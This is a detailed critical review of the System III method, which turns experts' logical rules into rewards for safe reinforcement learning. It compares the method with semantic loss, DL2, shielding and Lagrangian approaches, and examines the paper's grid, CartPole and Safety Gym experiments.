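# System III: Barez, Hasanbeig and Abate on using domain knowledge to keep learning agents safe

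## The argument for giving learning agents safety rules

System III is a method for training software agents to stay within safety limits that human experts write as logical rules. Fazl Barez, Hosein Hasanbeig and Alessandro Abate (2023) proposed it in *System III*, a short paper presented at a machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 and posted to the preprint server arXiv in April 2023. The agents learn by reinforcement learning (RL), in which they act, receive a numerical reward for the results, and gradually come to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. System III gives the agent an extra reward when a learned model predicts that the agent's next state will satisfy the expert's rule.

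Barez was then a doctoral researcher at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics and, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Fazl Barez*, a visiting scholar at Oxford, where Hasanbeig and Abate worked. (The preprint misspells their names as "Hosien Hasanbieg" and "Alesandro Abbate".) Hasanbeig and Abate had been combining logic with reinforcement learning since at least 2018, and their earlier papers matter for judging this one.

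The name builds on Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which divides human thought between a fast, automatic and intuitive System I and a slower, analytical System II. Barez and colleagues liken deep learning to the first and logical constraints to the second, and call the combination System III. Critics of two-system theories object that the definitions are vague and that the attributes assigned to each system do not consistently occur together. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend the distinction in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, concede that some of these objections have force against some of the theories, and prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes. The engineering argument does not depend on that dispute because it is not about human minds. The analogy is also loose, because the "slow" half of System III checks whether an inequality holds and does not deliberate.

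### Learning by trial

Barez and colleagues introduce the problem with a self-driving car that should respect the speed limit, obey stop signs and avoid collisions. In RL, the *state* describes the car's situation, such as its speed, its position in the lane and the locations of other road users. An *action* is something the controller can do next, such as brake or steer left. After each action, the car is in a new state and the training program issues a *reward*, a single number that might be positive for progress along the route and strongly negative for a collision. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Here it is a neural network that gives every available action a probability, and training adjusts the network to make actions with good consequences more probable.

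"Good" takes in more than the next moment. The agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of its face value.

The agent does not know in advance how the world responds to its actions, so it has to explore by trying them. Under ε-greedy, a common method, the agent takes the best action it knows most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. A car that makes ten decisions a second with ε at one per cent would take a random action about every ten seconds. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of the actions they select. The car's network learns that hitting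 a pedestrian is bad from the negative reward that follows, so the accident has to happen, probably more than once, before training can make it rarer.

### The premises

Barez and colleagues spread their case over an abstract and an introduction. Put in order, it runs:

1. RL needs extensive exploration.
2. In safety-critical settings, exploration itself does harm.
3. Experts already know many of the limits that the agent should respect.
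4. Earlier methods put such knowledge into the loss function, which takes large samples or heavy engineering.
5. So the knowledge should enter another way, as logical rules that people can read.

Standard methods do need to explore, for millions of steps even on relatively simple tasks, according to *KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020). But the learner need not always do the exploring, because it can learn from risks that people have already taken. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) trained a lane-changing policy on 147 hours of overhead recordings of German highways, which gave them about 20,000 recorded steps and some 5,000 lane changes. In simulation, the policy drove as well as one trained in the simulator when traffic was light (20 to 40 vehicles), though their performance differed in denser traffic. García and Fernández point out that the quality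 of the demonstrations limits how good the agent can become, and that the agent has no guidance in states the demonstrations don't cover. Recordings of competent drivers will contain few near-collisions, which are the states where guidance matters most.

It is easier to accept that exploration does harm. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) points out that existing methods tend to assume either that an agent may visit unsafe states regardless of the consequences, or that it can always get from any state to any other. These assumptions suit a video game but not a physical machine, which may break before it has finished exploring. The paper contrasts them with the approach of a novice helicopter pilot, who lifts slightly off the ground, lands at once, and hovers a little longer each time, always keeping a safe landing within reach.

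### What experts know and what they can write down

Some limits on driving are already numbers. Barez and colleagues write the car's obligations as a conjunction: its speed must lie between a lower and an upper bound, and its position must lie between the edges of the lane. They use first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists" as well as "and", "or" and "not", so one line can require a minimum distance from every object on the road. A road engineer who knows nothing about neural networks could read and correct such a rule.

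They also concede that producing expert constraints remains "challenging, understudied and domain-dependent". This is a large concession, because System III starts from a finished rule and offers no help in arriving at it. Two earlier papers show the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also use the example of a learner driver, but to make nearly the opposite point. Their learner knows that a car drifting to the right needs steering to the left, and that a larger drift needs a larger correction, but could not say how many degrees to steer or where a "large" drift begins. Kalweit and colleagues had a precise source for their keep-right rule in German traffic law, but still had to choose a ten-second gap as the trigger. They also added a comfort rule allowing at most two lane changes in ten seconds, and had to decide that safety takes priority when rules contradict each other. So the premise about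 expert knowledge holds for speed limits and clearances, but is much weaker for anything a good driver does by feel.

### Did earlier methods rely on the loss function?

The argument for a new method depends most on the claim that earlier ones fall short. Barez and colleagues write that previous efforts encode constraints in the loss function, the number that measures how badly a network is doing and that training reduces. They say this may require heavy domain-specific engineering and that such approaches rely on large sample sets. Of the four predecessors they discuss by name or description, two fit this account.

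Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a penalty to the ordinary loss of a network that classifies or predicts. The network's outputs are probabilities, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the chance that outputs drawn at random from them would satisfy a given rule. If the rule is "exactly one of these two labels is true" and the network gives each label 0.5, the chance of satisfying the rule is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.69. If the network gives 0.9 and 0.1, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to about 0.20. The penalty therefore pushes the network to favour one label strongly, even on a picture that nobody has labelled.

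Barez and colleagues' complaint about sample sizes doesn't fit this method well. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, the extra term raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% and added almost no computation. The complaint is partly fair, because the network also trained on roughly 50,000 unlabelled images. But in a second test, on finding shortest paths through a small grid, Xu and colleagues had only 1,600 examples in all, and the share of outputs that formed a valid path rose from 7% to 70%. A better objection is that three in ten outputs still broke the rule after training, a failure rate too high for a car.

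Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translate logical rules into a loss by a short recipe. The rule "speed is at most 50" becomes max(speed − 50, 0), which is 10 at a speed of 60 and zero at any permitted speed. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Fischer and colleagues prove that the total is zero exactly when the rule holds. The user states the rule and the software does the translation, which they present as the alternative to hardcoding each constraint by hand, so the charge of heavy engineering misses. (Barez and colleagues also describe DL2 as fuzzy logic, which grades truth between 0 and 1. DL2's values run from zero upwards without limit, and *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) keeps it apart from the fuzzy methods for that reason.)

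Both methods are designed for networks that learn from data, mostly collections of images. Such a network does not act in the world while it trains, so unsafe exploration never arises. Neither method attempts the task Barez and colleagues have in mind, so neither has failed at it.

The other two predecessors do concern RL, but neither introduces knowledge through the loss. KoGuN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds fuzzy rules into the policy itself. Each rule has the form "if the pole leans this way and is falling this way, push the cart that way". A second network refines the rules' output, and the rules' share in the decision shrinks from 70% to 10% over training. Barez and colleagues object that KoGuN assumes perfect knowledge of the state space and rules that capture all of it, and that it amounts to hard-coding actions. But Zhang and colleagues say they expect human knowledge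 to be imprecise and to cover only a small part of the state space, so they make the rules' weights trainable. A KoGuN rule specifies the action to take, whereas a System III rule describes the states to stay in and leaves the agent to work out how. Experts can often describe those states even when they don't know which actions to take. KoGuN is also designed to speed up learning and does not guarantee safety.

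Kalweit and colleagues start from Q-learning, in which the agent estimates, for every action in every state, the total reward that would follow. Ordinary Q-learning updates these estimates on the assumption that the agent will take the best action at the next step. The constrained version uses the best *permitted* action instead. In their example, the agent chooses between routes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the route worth 3 passes through an unsafe state. An agent that learns without the rule heads for the 3, is blocked when the rule is applied later, and can then reach only the 1, whereas an agent that learns with the rule takes the 2.

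The experiments by Kalweit and colleagues bear on System III more directly than Barez and colleagues acknowledge. They compared their method with penalties in the loss and penalties in the reward, trying 50 settings of each on simulated lane changes. Both kinds of penalty produced either fast cars that often broke the comfort and keep-right rules or slow cars that mostly kept them. This supports the suspicion of loss terms, but it counts equally against penalties in the reward, which is where System III puts its rules. The comparison is not decisive, because the car had only three actions and a planner to tell it which were safe, and the method as it stands could not handle a robot's continuous steering and throttle. Barez and colleagues answer that their approach leaves existing RL software unchanged, and that they believe some actions become so improbable that they are in effect prohibited,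 though those actions remain possible.

The most awkward evidence against the claim comes from the co-authors' own earlier work. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) wrote tasks in linear temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual connectives. Their algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the agent's progress in fulfilling it, and derives the reward from that progress. They show that maximising this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The method therefore applies a logical rule through the reward, without changing the loss function. Their 2020 paper on cautious RL added protection during training. The agent predicts which nearby actions could be unsafe, avoids them, and widens its range as its knowledge improves. Barez and colleagues describe this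 whole line of work in one sentence, as defining safety by the behaviour of the *learnt* policy.

The survey by García and Fernández, which Barez and colleagues cite for the point about engineering, does not support the general claim either. One of its two main branches covers methods that change how the agent explores without changing its objective, often by using a teacher or prior knowledge of the task.

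A narrower argument remains. Rules about states are easier to write than instructions about actions, and a distance or speed limit can be written without an automaton. A method that accepts such rules and runs on top of standard RL software would be convenient, and none of the four named predecessors quite provides one. But readability is no reason to put the rules in the reward rather than the loss, since DL2's rules are just as readable. Moving a rule into the reward also doesn't remove the circularity that motivated the paper, because the agent still has to act before it learns what the rule is worth. García and Fernández found that with most methods that alter the objective, agents return to dangerous situations repeatedly until their estimates become accurate.

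## How a written rule becomes a reward

In System III, an expert's rule is a formula φ(s) that is either true or false of a state s. Barez and colleagues give the example of parking between two objects:

φ(s) = ∀ objectᵢ : lb ≤ ‖s − objectᵢ‖

Here ∀ means "for all", ‖s − objectᵢ‖ is the agent's distance from object i, and lb is a lower bound that the expert chooses. If lb is half a metre, the formula is true whenever the agent is at least half a metre from both objects. Over a finite list, "for all" is shorthand for joining the conditions with "and", so checking the rule takes one comparison per object.

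A rule can also offer alternatives, as in the one for approaching a traffic light:

φ(s) = (lb ≤ ‖s − obj‖) ∨ (velocity ≤ v_limit ∧ ‖s − obj‖ ≤ ub)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ub is an upper bound. Suppose lb and ub are both 20 metres and v_limit is 5 metres per second. A car 30 metres from the light satisfies the rule at any speed, while a car 12 metres away satisfies it at 4 metres per second but not at 10. Barez and colleagues explain the rule as telling the agent to decrease its speed near the light, which isn't quite what the formula requires. A car braking from 15 to 10 metres per second still violates it, and one accelerating from 2 to 4 does not.

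φ refers to a single state, so it cannot express an order of events or a duration, such as "once the valve opens, keep it open for three seconds", unless the state includes a timer. Hasanbeig and Abate's earlier work used temporal logic, which can express both.

Whether the agent breaks the rule also depends on how distance is measured. Barez and colleagues use p-norms, a family that includes straight-line distance (p = 2) and the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances (p = 1), but they do not give p. A hazard one cell across and one cell up is 1.41 cells away by the straight-line measure and 2 cells away by the sum. If lb is 2, the agent breaks the rule under the straight-line measure but not under the sum.

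Barez and colleagues title their section on rules "Constraints Evaluation Using SMT". SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) is a technique in which a program searches for values that would make a formula true. They describe no such solver, and elsewhere they list not relying on SAT solvers, which are related but simpler, as an advantage over the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues. System III needs neither kind of solver because the state being checked fixes every value in the formula, leaving only arithmetic.

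### One training step

At time t the agent is in state sₜ. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy network, whose adjustable weights are θ_P, gives the available actions probabilities, and the program draws an action aₜ from them.
2. The forward model f, a network with weights θ_F, takes sₜ and aₜ and predicts the next state, ŝₜ₊₁.
3. The program checks the rule on the prediction. The constraint reward rᶜ is 1 if φ(ŝₜ₊₁) is true and 0 if it is false.
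4. The agent carries out aₜ, whatever the result of the check. The environment moves to the real next state, sₜ₊₁, and returns its own reward rᵉ for progress on the task.
5. The total reward is the sum that Barez and colleagues define, rₜ = rᵉ + rᶜ.
6. Training updates both networks.

The forward model learns by reducing its prediction error,

L_F = Σₜ (f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁)²

which adds up the squared differences between predicted and real states. The policy learns through A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard algorithm that runs several copies of the agent in parallel. It estimates how much reward to expect from each state, then makes an action more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. One objective combines the two:

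minimise over θ_P and θ_F: −λ E[Σₜ γ rₜ] + β L_F

E is the average over the runs that the policy produces, γ is the discount factor, and the minus sign turns maximising reward into minimising a loss. The weights λ and β are fixed, at 0.15 and 0.3 in the experiments. (As printed, γ has no exponent, so it would shrink every reward equally instead of discounting later ones. This is presumably a slip, since the paper's definition of the return has γᵗ.)

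It is not obvious why the rule should apply to the predicted next state rather than to the real one. By the time training uses the reward, the program already has the real next state, because the forward model's loss requires it. Checking the real state would be more accurate and take no extra work. Barez and colleagues justify the model by saying that model-based methods need less data, but such methods usually save data by letting the agent train on simulated experience. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) start from states the agent has visited and run their learned model ten steps ahead, so that the policy can learn from simulated accidents. Barez and colleagues describe no such training, and in their design the agent actually takes every action that the rule scores.

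### The slippery grid

The paper's running example is a robot on a 20×20 grid that can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. Hasanbeig and colleagues described the same grid in nearly the same words in their 2020 paper on cautious RL. A move succeeds 85% of the time, and otherwise the robot ends up in a random neighbouring cell or stays put. To reach its target, it must cross a bridge with unsafe cells around it. The rule requires the robot to stay at least a distance lb from every unsafe cell. In one place Barez and colleagues reverse the inequality, printing ‖s − unsafeᵢ‖ ≤ lb, which would reward the robot for staying close to every unsafe cell. The figure caption and the definition of the reward give it correctly.

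The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Let lb be 2, and suppose the robot can stop anywhere on the floor, not only at the centre of a cell. Predicted distances of 1.9 and 0.1 both earn no reward, although the first nearly satisfies the constraint and the second is almost a fall. Barez and colleagues write that the reward reflects the "degree" to which the agent satisfies the constraints, and that they evaluate the "likelihood" of satisfaction, but the formula is a yes-or-no test. A graded penalty like DL2's would score the two shortfalls as 0.1 and 1.9, which would give the learner a direction in which to improve.

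System III adds no margin for model uncertainty, so if the model predicts a distance of 2.1 and the robot lands at 1.8, the robot earns the full point while breaking the rule. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as a general weakness of planning with imperfect models. They increase the predicted cost of an action when the model is uncertain, and adjust the increase using the costs the agent actually incurs.

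On a slippery floor, the forward model's errors are also systematic. Barez and colleagues describe the model as returning a distribution over next states, but the squared-error loss trains it to predict only the average. Suppose the bridge is one cell wide and the robot slips 15% of the time, with an equal chance of ending up in any of the four adjacent cells or its own. Each step along the bridge then carries a 6% chance of falling off (15% × 2/5). Slips in opposite directions cancel in the average, so a well-trained model predicts that the robot will be 0.85 of a cell further along the bridge and centred on its width. With lb = 1, that prediction satisfies the rule. The robot therefore collects its point at every step, although a five-step crossing ends in a fall about 27% of the time.

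With lb = 2, no position on the bridge satisfies the rule, and the robot loses five points by crossing. Whether it crosses, and so breaks the rule, depends on the scale of the task reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the run ends at the target or in a hazard. A robot that waits in a safe spot forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 10. A target worth 100 at the far end of the bridge is worth about 59 after discounting and about 43 after also allowing for falls, so the robot crosses. If the target is worth 10, crossing is worth about 4, so the robot never leaves its safe spot.

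### The missing weight on safety

λ looks like the setting that should control this. Barez and colleagues describe it as weighing the policy's loss against "the importance of satisfying the constraint". But λ multiplies rₜ, which already contains both rewards. Doubling it turns 43 against 10 into 86 against 20, and the robot still crosses. All λ can change is how strongly the policy's updates count relative to the forward model's. Making safety matter more would take a separate weight on rᶜ, and the objective has none.

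The mismatch probably originates in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017). That paper describes an agent with a very similar structure, in which a forward model generates an extra reward that the program adds to the environment's. The agent earns the extra reward when its prediction is wrong, which encourages it to explore. The objective has the same −λ and βL_F terms, plus a term for a third network. The paper describes λ as weighing the policy's loss against the importance of *learning* the extra reward, which is accurate because the remaining terms train the networks that produce it. *System III* uses almost the same sentence but replaces the last phrase with "satisfying the constraint", which makes the description inaccurate. Barez and colleagues do not cite the curiosity paper.

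Read literally, the joint objective also minimises over θ_F a quantity that includes the constraint reward, so a forward model could lower the total by predicting safe states that do not occur. This probably would not happen under gradient training, because a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no useful gradient, and the paper's text says the forward model learns only from its prediction error.

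Adding a weight on rᶜ would help, but somebody would have to choose it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is unsuitable for a non-negotiable requirement because it sets the trade-off between safety and performance rather than the level of safety the designer wants. In one of their examples, finding a weight that made a network 50% sparse took seven full training runs. They recommend methods that state the required level directly, such as a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty while the system violates the limit and lowers it once the system is well within the limit. System III in effect uses a fixed weight of 1, whatever the units of the task reward.

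Under strong assumptions it is possible to calculate how large a penalty must be. Thomas and colleagues treat an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives −C at every later step, and prove that the best policy never takes an unsafe action if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest task rewards. H is the greatest number of steps that can pass between an accident becoming unavoidable and its happening. With task rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 10, C must exceed about 1.9. The proof assumes that H is finite and that the environment is deterministic. The version for a learned model also requires that the model output a set of possible next states that always includes the true one.

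H is included to handle cases like a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop. The car has not hit anyone yet, so a rule against collisions still holds in the next state and System III gives the agent the point. Because the agent maximises total reward, the points it loses later may eventually teach it to avoid that position, but it loses those points by having the collision.

### Reward shaping under another name

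System III fits the definition of reward shaping, which is giving an agent additional rewards during training to guide it. Hasanbeig and colleagues use the term for their own conversion of logic into reward. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reward shaping as one of three main approaches to safe RL, alongside constraining the agent with a separate cost function and blocking unsafe actions.

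Shaping theory helps show what the constraint reward can do. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives every state a score and the agent moves from s to s′. The agent gains reward for progress and loses it for going back, so it gains nothing by travelling in a circle. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that this form also preserves the ranking of all other policies. With any other form, the designer can't rule out a change in the best policy without knowing more about the environment. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the result, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect a shaping reward.

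System III's reward does not have this form, since it gives a point for every safe prediction, including the hundredth in the same spot. That is why the robot in the grid could earn 10 by waiting. But a designer who wants safer behaviour has to give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because a safety reward with that guarantee could speed up learning but could not stop a reckless policy from being the best one. The extra reward may then change the behaviour in unintended ways, which the designer must check for separately.

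Barez and colleagues claim that their method leaves existing RL software unchanged, and this is largely right. An algorithm such as A3C receives a number as its reward at each step and works the same way wherever the number comes from. Somebody still has to build and train a forward model, and its loss appears in the combined objective, but it is a separate network. Every form of reward shaping has this convenience, but System III also gives the reward a source that people can read.

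### Checking an action before the agent takes it

In System III, the rule helps to compute rewards during training. Barez and colleagues describe no check that could stop an action during or after training. Once training ends, the policy network acts alone, and the rule affects its actions only through the weights learned in training. The finished agent is therefore entirely System I, the fast, intuitive actor in the analogy, although the name System III suggests a reasoner working alongside it that could step in before it makes a mistake.

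Shielding is closer to the analogy. A shield is a separate program between the learner and the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. The shield operates during training and can stay in place afterwards.

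Their main example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. To build the shield, a program treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It finds every situation from which the controller can stay safe forever, and forbids any action that might lead out of that set. The shield will not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six. System III's one-step check would give the agent its point for opening the valve at 94 litres, because the level would be at most 96 a second later, even though the tank could overflow two seconds after that.

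Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never violates the specification, and that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. The proof requires an abstract model, written in advance, that allows for everything the real environment might do. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield gives no protection against a state the model wrongly marks as harmless, and that no shield can ensure that a camera has recognised an object correctly. Computing a shield for a realistic environment can also be very demanding.

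A shield that absolutely guarantees safety can rule out too much. On the slippery bridge, it would forbid crossing because any step might end in a fall. Probabilistic shields instead block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. The same review reports an experiment with a simulated delivery drone that wind pushed off course 5% of the time. Drones with shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps learned faster and earned more reward than drones with no shield or with one that allowed no risk.

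Writing the model has become easier for simulated worlds. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single function call generates the model from a grid environment, such as one with a slippery cliff above lava. The program then computes the shield once, before training starts. This requires a simulator whose dynamics the program can read, which a robot in an unfamiliar building does not have.

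Cautious RL, a 2020 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, needs less advance knowledge. The robot starts with a belief about how its moves work, which may be wrong, and can see which cells are unsafe within a short radius. Before each move, it estimates each action's highest probability of leading to an unsafe cell within the next few steps, and it excludes actions whose probability is at or above a set threshold. At first, only the least risky action is available in each state, and others become available as the robot revisits that state. A Q-learning algorithm learns the best policy for the task at the same time.

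On the slippery grid, the robot ended in an unsafe cell in none of its training episodes with this protection and in 36.48% of them without it. It also settled on a policy after 170 episodes instead of 500. In a harder test, the game Pac-Man, the protection cut failures from 52.69% to 10.77%, so it does not make training as safe as a correct shield would. Hasanbeig and colleagues guarantee that learning converges on a policy with the highest possible probability of satisfying the task's formula, given finitely many states and unlimited visits to each. Safety during training holds only up to some level of probability. The grid result was also partly due to favourable settings. They deliberately chose a risk threshold of 0.82, close to the 85% chance of a successful move, and a viewing radius close to the gap at the bridge. They advise more conservative values where the environment is unknown.

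System III requires less than either method. It needs a rule and enough experience to train a forward model, but no model written in advance and no prior belief about the robot's movements. It does not guarantee anything about behaviour during or after training, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. The grid experiment does not provide that evidence. Barez and colleagues map the value the robot assigns to each cell, with lb at zero (where the rule is always true) and above zero, but they do not count the falls.

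## What the experiments measured

Besides the grid, Barez and colleagues tested System III on a pole-balancing task and on simulated robots moving among obstacles. They conclude that in all tasks it made exploration safer and improved sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needed less experience to learn. The robot results favour System III on safety, but it is hard to tell what the safety score counts. Only the pole-balancing test gives evidence about how fast the agent learns.

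### Balancing a pole

CartPole is a standard exercise from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of tasks for comparing RL algorithms. A pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. It earns a point for every step, up to 500, and the run ends early if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. The rule that Barez and colleagues add sets limits on the same two quantities:

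φ(s) = (lb ≤ x ≤ ub) ∧ (lb ≤ k ≤ ub)

where x is the cart's position and k the pole's angle. (The formula uses the same two bounds for a distance and an angle, which is presumably shorthand, and the paper does not give their values.)

Training lasted a million steps. After every 400 steps, Barez, Hasanbeig and Abate saved the network and ran it for 1,000 steps without further learning, recording its score and how well it kept to the limits. They averaged the results over ten instances of the model and compared them with those of unconstrained PPO, a standard algorithm described below. They show the results only as smoothed curves. They report that even this simple rule made exploration safer and learning faster.

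That is believable, partly because the task makes it easy. A nearly upright pole on a cart near the centre is both safe and high-scoring, so the constraint reward and the task reward favour the same behaviour, whereas they conflicted on the slippery bridge. CartPole therefore doesn't test what System III does when acting safely reduces the task reward.

The faster learning may also have a simpler cause. Barez and colleagues delayed the task reward by accumulating it and delivering it every d steps, which makes it harder for the agent to work out which pushes helped. If the constraint reward still arrived at every step, as it did in the robot experiments, System III had frequent feedback that PPO lacked. Any frequent reward for keeping the pole upright might then have produced the same gain, even without logic or a forward model.

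### Robots among obstacles

The robot experiments use Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that each environment returns two separate numbers at every step. The reward measures progress on a task such as reaching a goal or pressing a highlighted button. The cost is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

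Barez and colleagues used three robots. Point moves on a flat surface and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can avoid obstacles. Each robot faced either static obstacles alone or static and moving ones together. The static obstacles include circles on the floor that the robot must not enter and pillars it must not touch. The moving ones are blocks called gremlins.

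Barez, Hasanbeig and Abate compared System III with four other methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) both improve the policy in small steps. TRPO limits how far the policy may change at each update, and PPO gets a similar effect with less computation. Both maximise the task reward without taking the cost into account.

The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, apply the Lagrangian method to the same two algorithms. They look for the policy that maximises

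J_r − μ(J_c − d)

where J_r is the average reward per episode, J_c the average cost per episode, and d the cost that the designer will tolerate. The multiplier μ sets the price of an unsafe step. If d is 25 and the robot averages 60 unsafe steps per episode, μ rises until safety is worth more to the robot than speed. If the average drops to 15, μ falls and the robot can take more risks. So a Lagrangian agent aims to stay within its budget and has no reason to bring violations down to zero. Ray and colleagues set d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows violations in 2.5% of steps.

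### The scores

The table shows the summary scores that Barez and colleagues report beside the averages of the six results in their appendix (three robots, two sets of obstacles). Each pair is return / constraint satisfaction, where return is the task reward, scaled so that PPO earns 1.0.

| Method | Summary scores | Average of the six results |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 / 0.16 | 1.00 / 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.15 / 0.83 | 0.53 / 0.65 |
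| TRPO | 1.0 / 0.42 | 1.00 / 0.42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
| System III | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.95 |

Four of the five rows agree to within about 0.01, but the PPO-Lagrangian row does not. No weighting of the six results could produce its summary figures, because PPO-Lagrangian's lowest return among them is 0.21 and its highest satisfaction is 0.73. Either at least one of the two tables is wrong or they describe different runs. In the summary, PPO-Lagrangian appears to have stayed safe by almost giving up the task, whereas in the detailed results it did half the task and was not very safe. System III does better on both measures in both tables.

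System III was also consistently safer than the other methods. Its satisfaction ranged from 0.93 to 0.96 across the six settings, and no other method exceeded 0.89 in any setting. It also had a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian in all six. PPO-Lagrangian was the only constrained method to beat it on return, with 0.88 against 0.82 for Doggo with moving obstacles, but PPO-Lagrangian's satisfaction there was 0.62, compared with 0.93 for System III.

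Each result averages three training runs that started from different random seeds, and the tables have no error bars. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each method 20 times on similar robot tasks to measure how much the number of runs matters. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the average score in either direction, and with five it extended 22%. With an interval of 40%, a return of 0.75 could easily be 0.5 or 1.0, so the lead over TRPO-Lagrangian with Car and moving obstacles (0.75 against 0.73) is too small to be evidence by itself. The safety lead is much less likely to be luck because it recurs in six settings.

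Barez and colleagues note that the methods with the highest returns were the least safe, and suggest that the environment's reward does not capture what the designer wants. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues deliberately kept safety out of the reward, and included unconstrained algorithms to show that doing well at the task does not automatically make a robot safe. Safety does not have to reduce performance much. Tomilin and colleagues show one episode in which a PPO robot drives through the hazards and reaches 33 goals, while a robot trained with a safety constraint avoids most of the hazards and reaches 31.

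### What counts as satisfaction?

Barez and colleagues say only that a safety score of 0 means no satisfaction and 1 means full satisfaction. The score is most naturally read as the share of steps on which the robot was safe. On that reading, a Lagrangian agent that used its full budget of 25 would score 0.975, higher than System III. The budget could therefore explain only a small part of the Lagrangian methods' low scores. PPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.65 would mean 350 unsafe steps per episode, 14 times the budget.

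The scores also look odd next to the original benchmark's results. An unconstrained PPO agent with a satisfaction of 0.16 would be unsafe on 840 steps out of 1,000. In Ray and colleagues' learning curves, unconstrained agents were unsafe on roughly 300 steps per episode in the worst environments and far fewer in the easier ones. In that benchmark, the Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably" kept to their limit on unsafe steps but learned almost nothing with Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0 of PPO's return and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05. In the System III experiments, the same two methods earned between 0.67 and 0.88 with Doggo and broke the constraints often. They would behave this way with a much looser limit or a weaker penalty, but the paper does not report the limit.

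The score may instead count how often the robot satisfied the System III rule. That rule can be stricter than Safety Gym's cost, since it requires the robot to keep a margin around each hazard, while the cost may apply only inside the hazard. This would help explain PPO's very low score. But the comparison would be unfair, because System III would have trained on the quantity the score measures, while the Lagrangian methods trained on a different one.

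### Training on the rule alone

In Safety Gym, Barez and colleagues did not add the constraint reward to the environment's reward. They write that they "fully ignored" the environment's reward, so the agent learned only from the rule. The task therefore had to be part of the rule, which for the button task is:

φ(s) = (∀ hazardᵢ : lb_h ≤ ‖s − hazardᵢ‖ ≤ D) ∧ (∀ goal_buttonᵢ : ‖s − goal_buttonᵢ‖ ≤ D)

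The robot must stay at least lb_h from every hazard and within D of the button it has to press. D stands here for a bound that the paper calls "max_distance_pair_button" but does not define.

This formula could not teach a robot to press the button. The same D applies to the hazards, so the robot must also stay within D of every hazard in the arena. If the furthest hazard is three metres from the button, D must be at least three metres, or the rule would be false even at the button. With D at three metres, the robot earns its point at any spot that is clear of the hazards and within three metres of everything on the list. It can stay there for the whole episode and collect the maximum reward without pressing anything.

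Yet System III reportedly earned about three quarters of PPO's return. The experiments may have used something other than the printed rule, such as a reward that grows as the robot gets closer to the button. Either way, the Safety Gym experiments do not test the sum of task reward and constraint reward that defines the method. They do not show whether a point per safe step would keep a robot out of danger when taking risks earns a high task reward.

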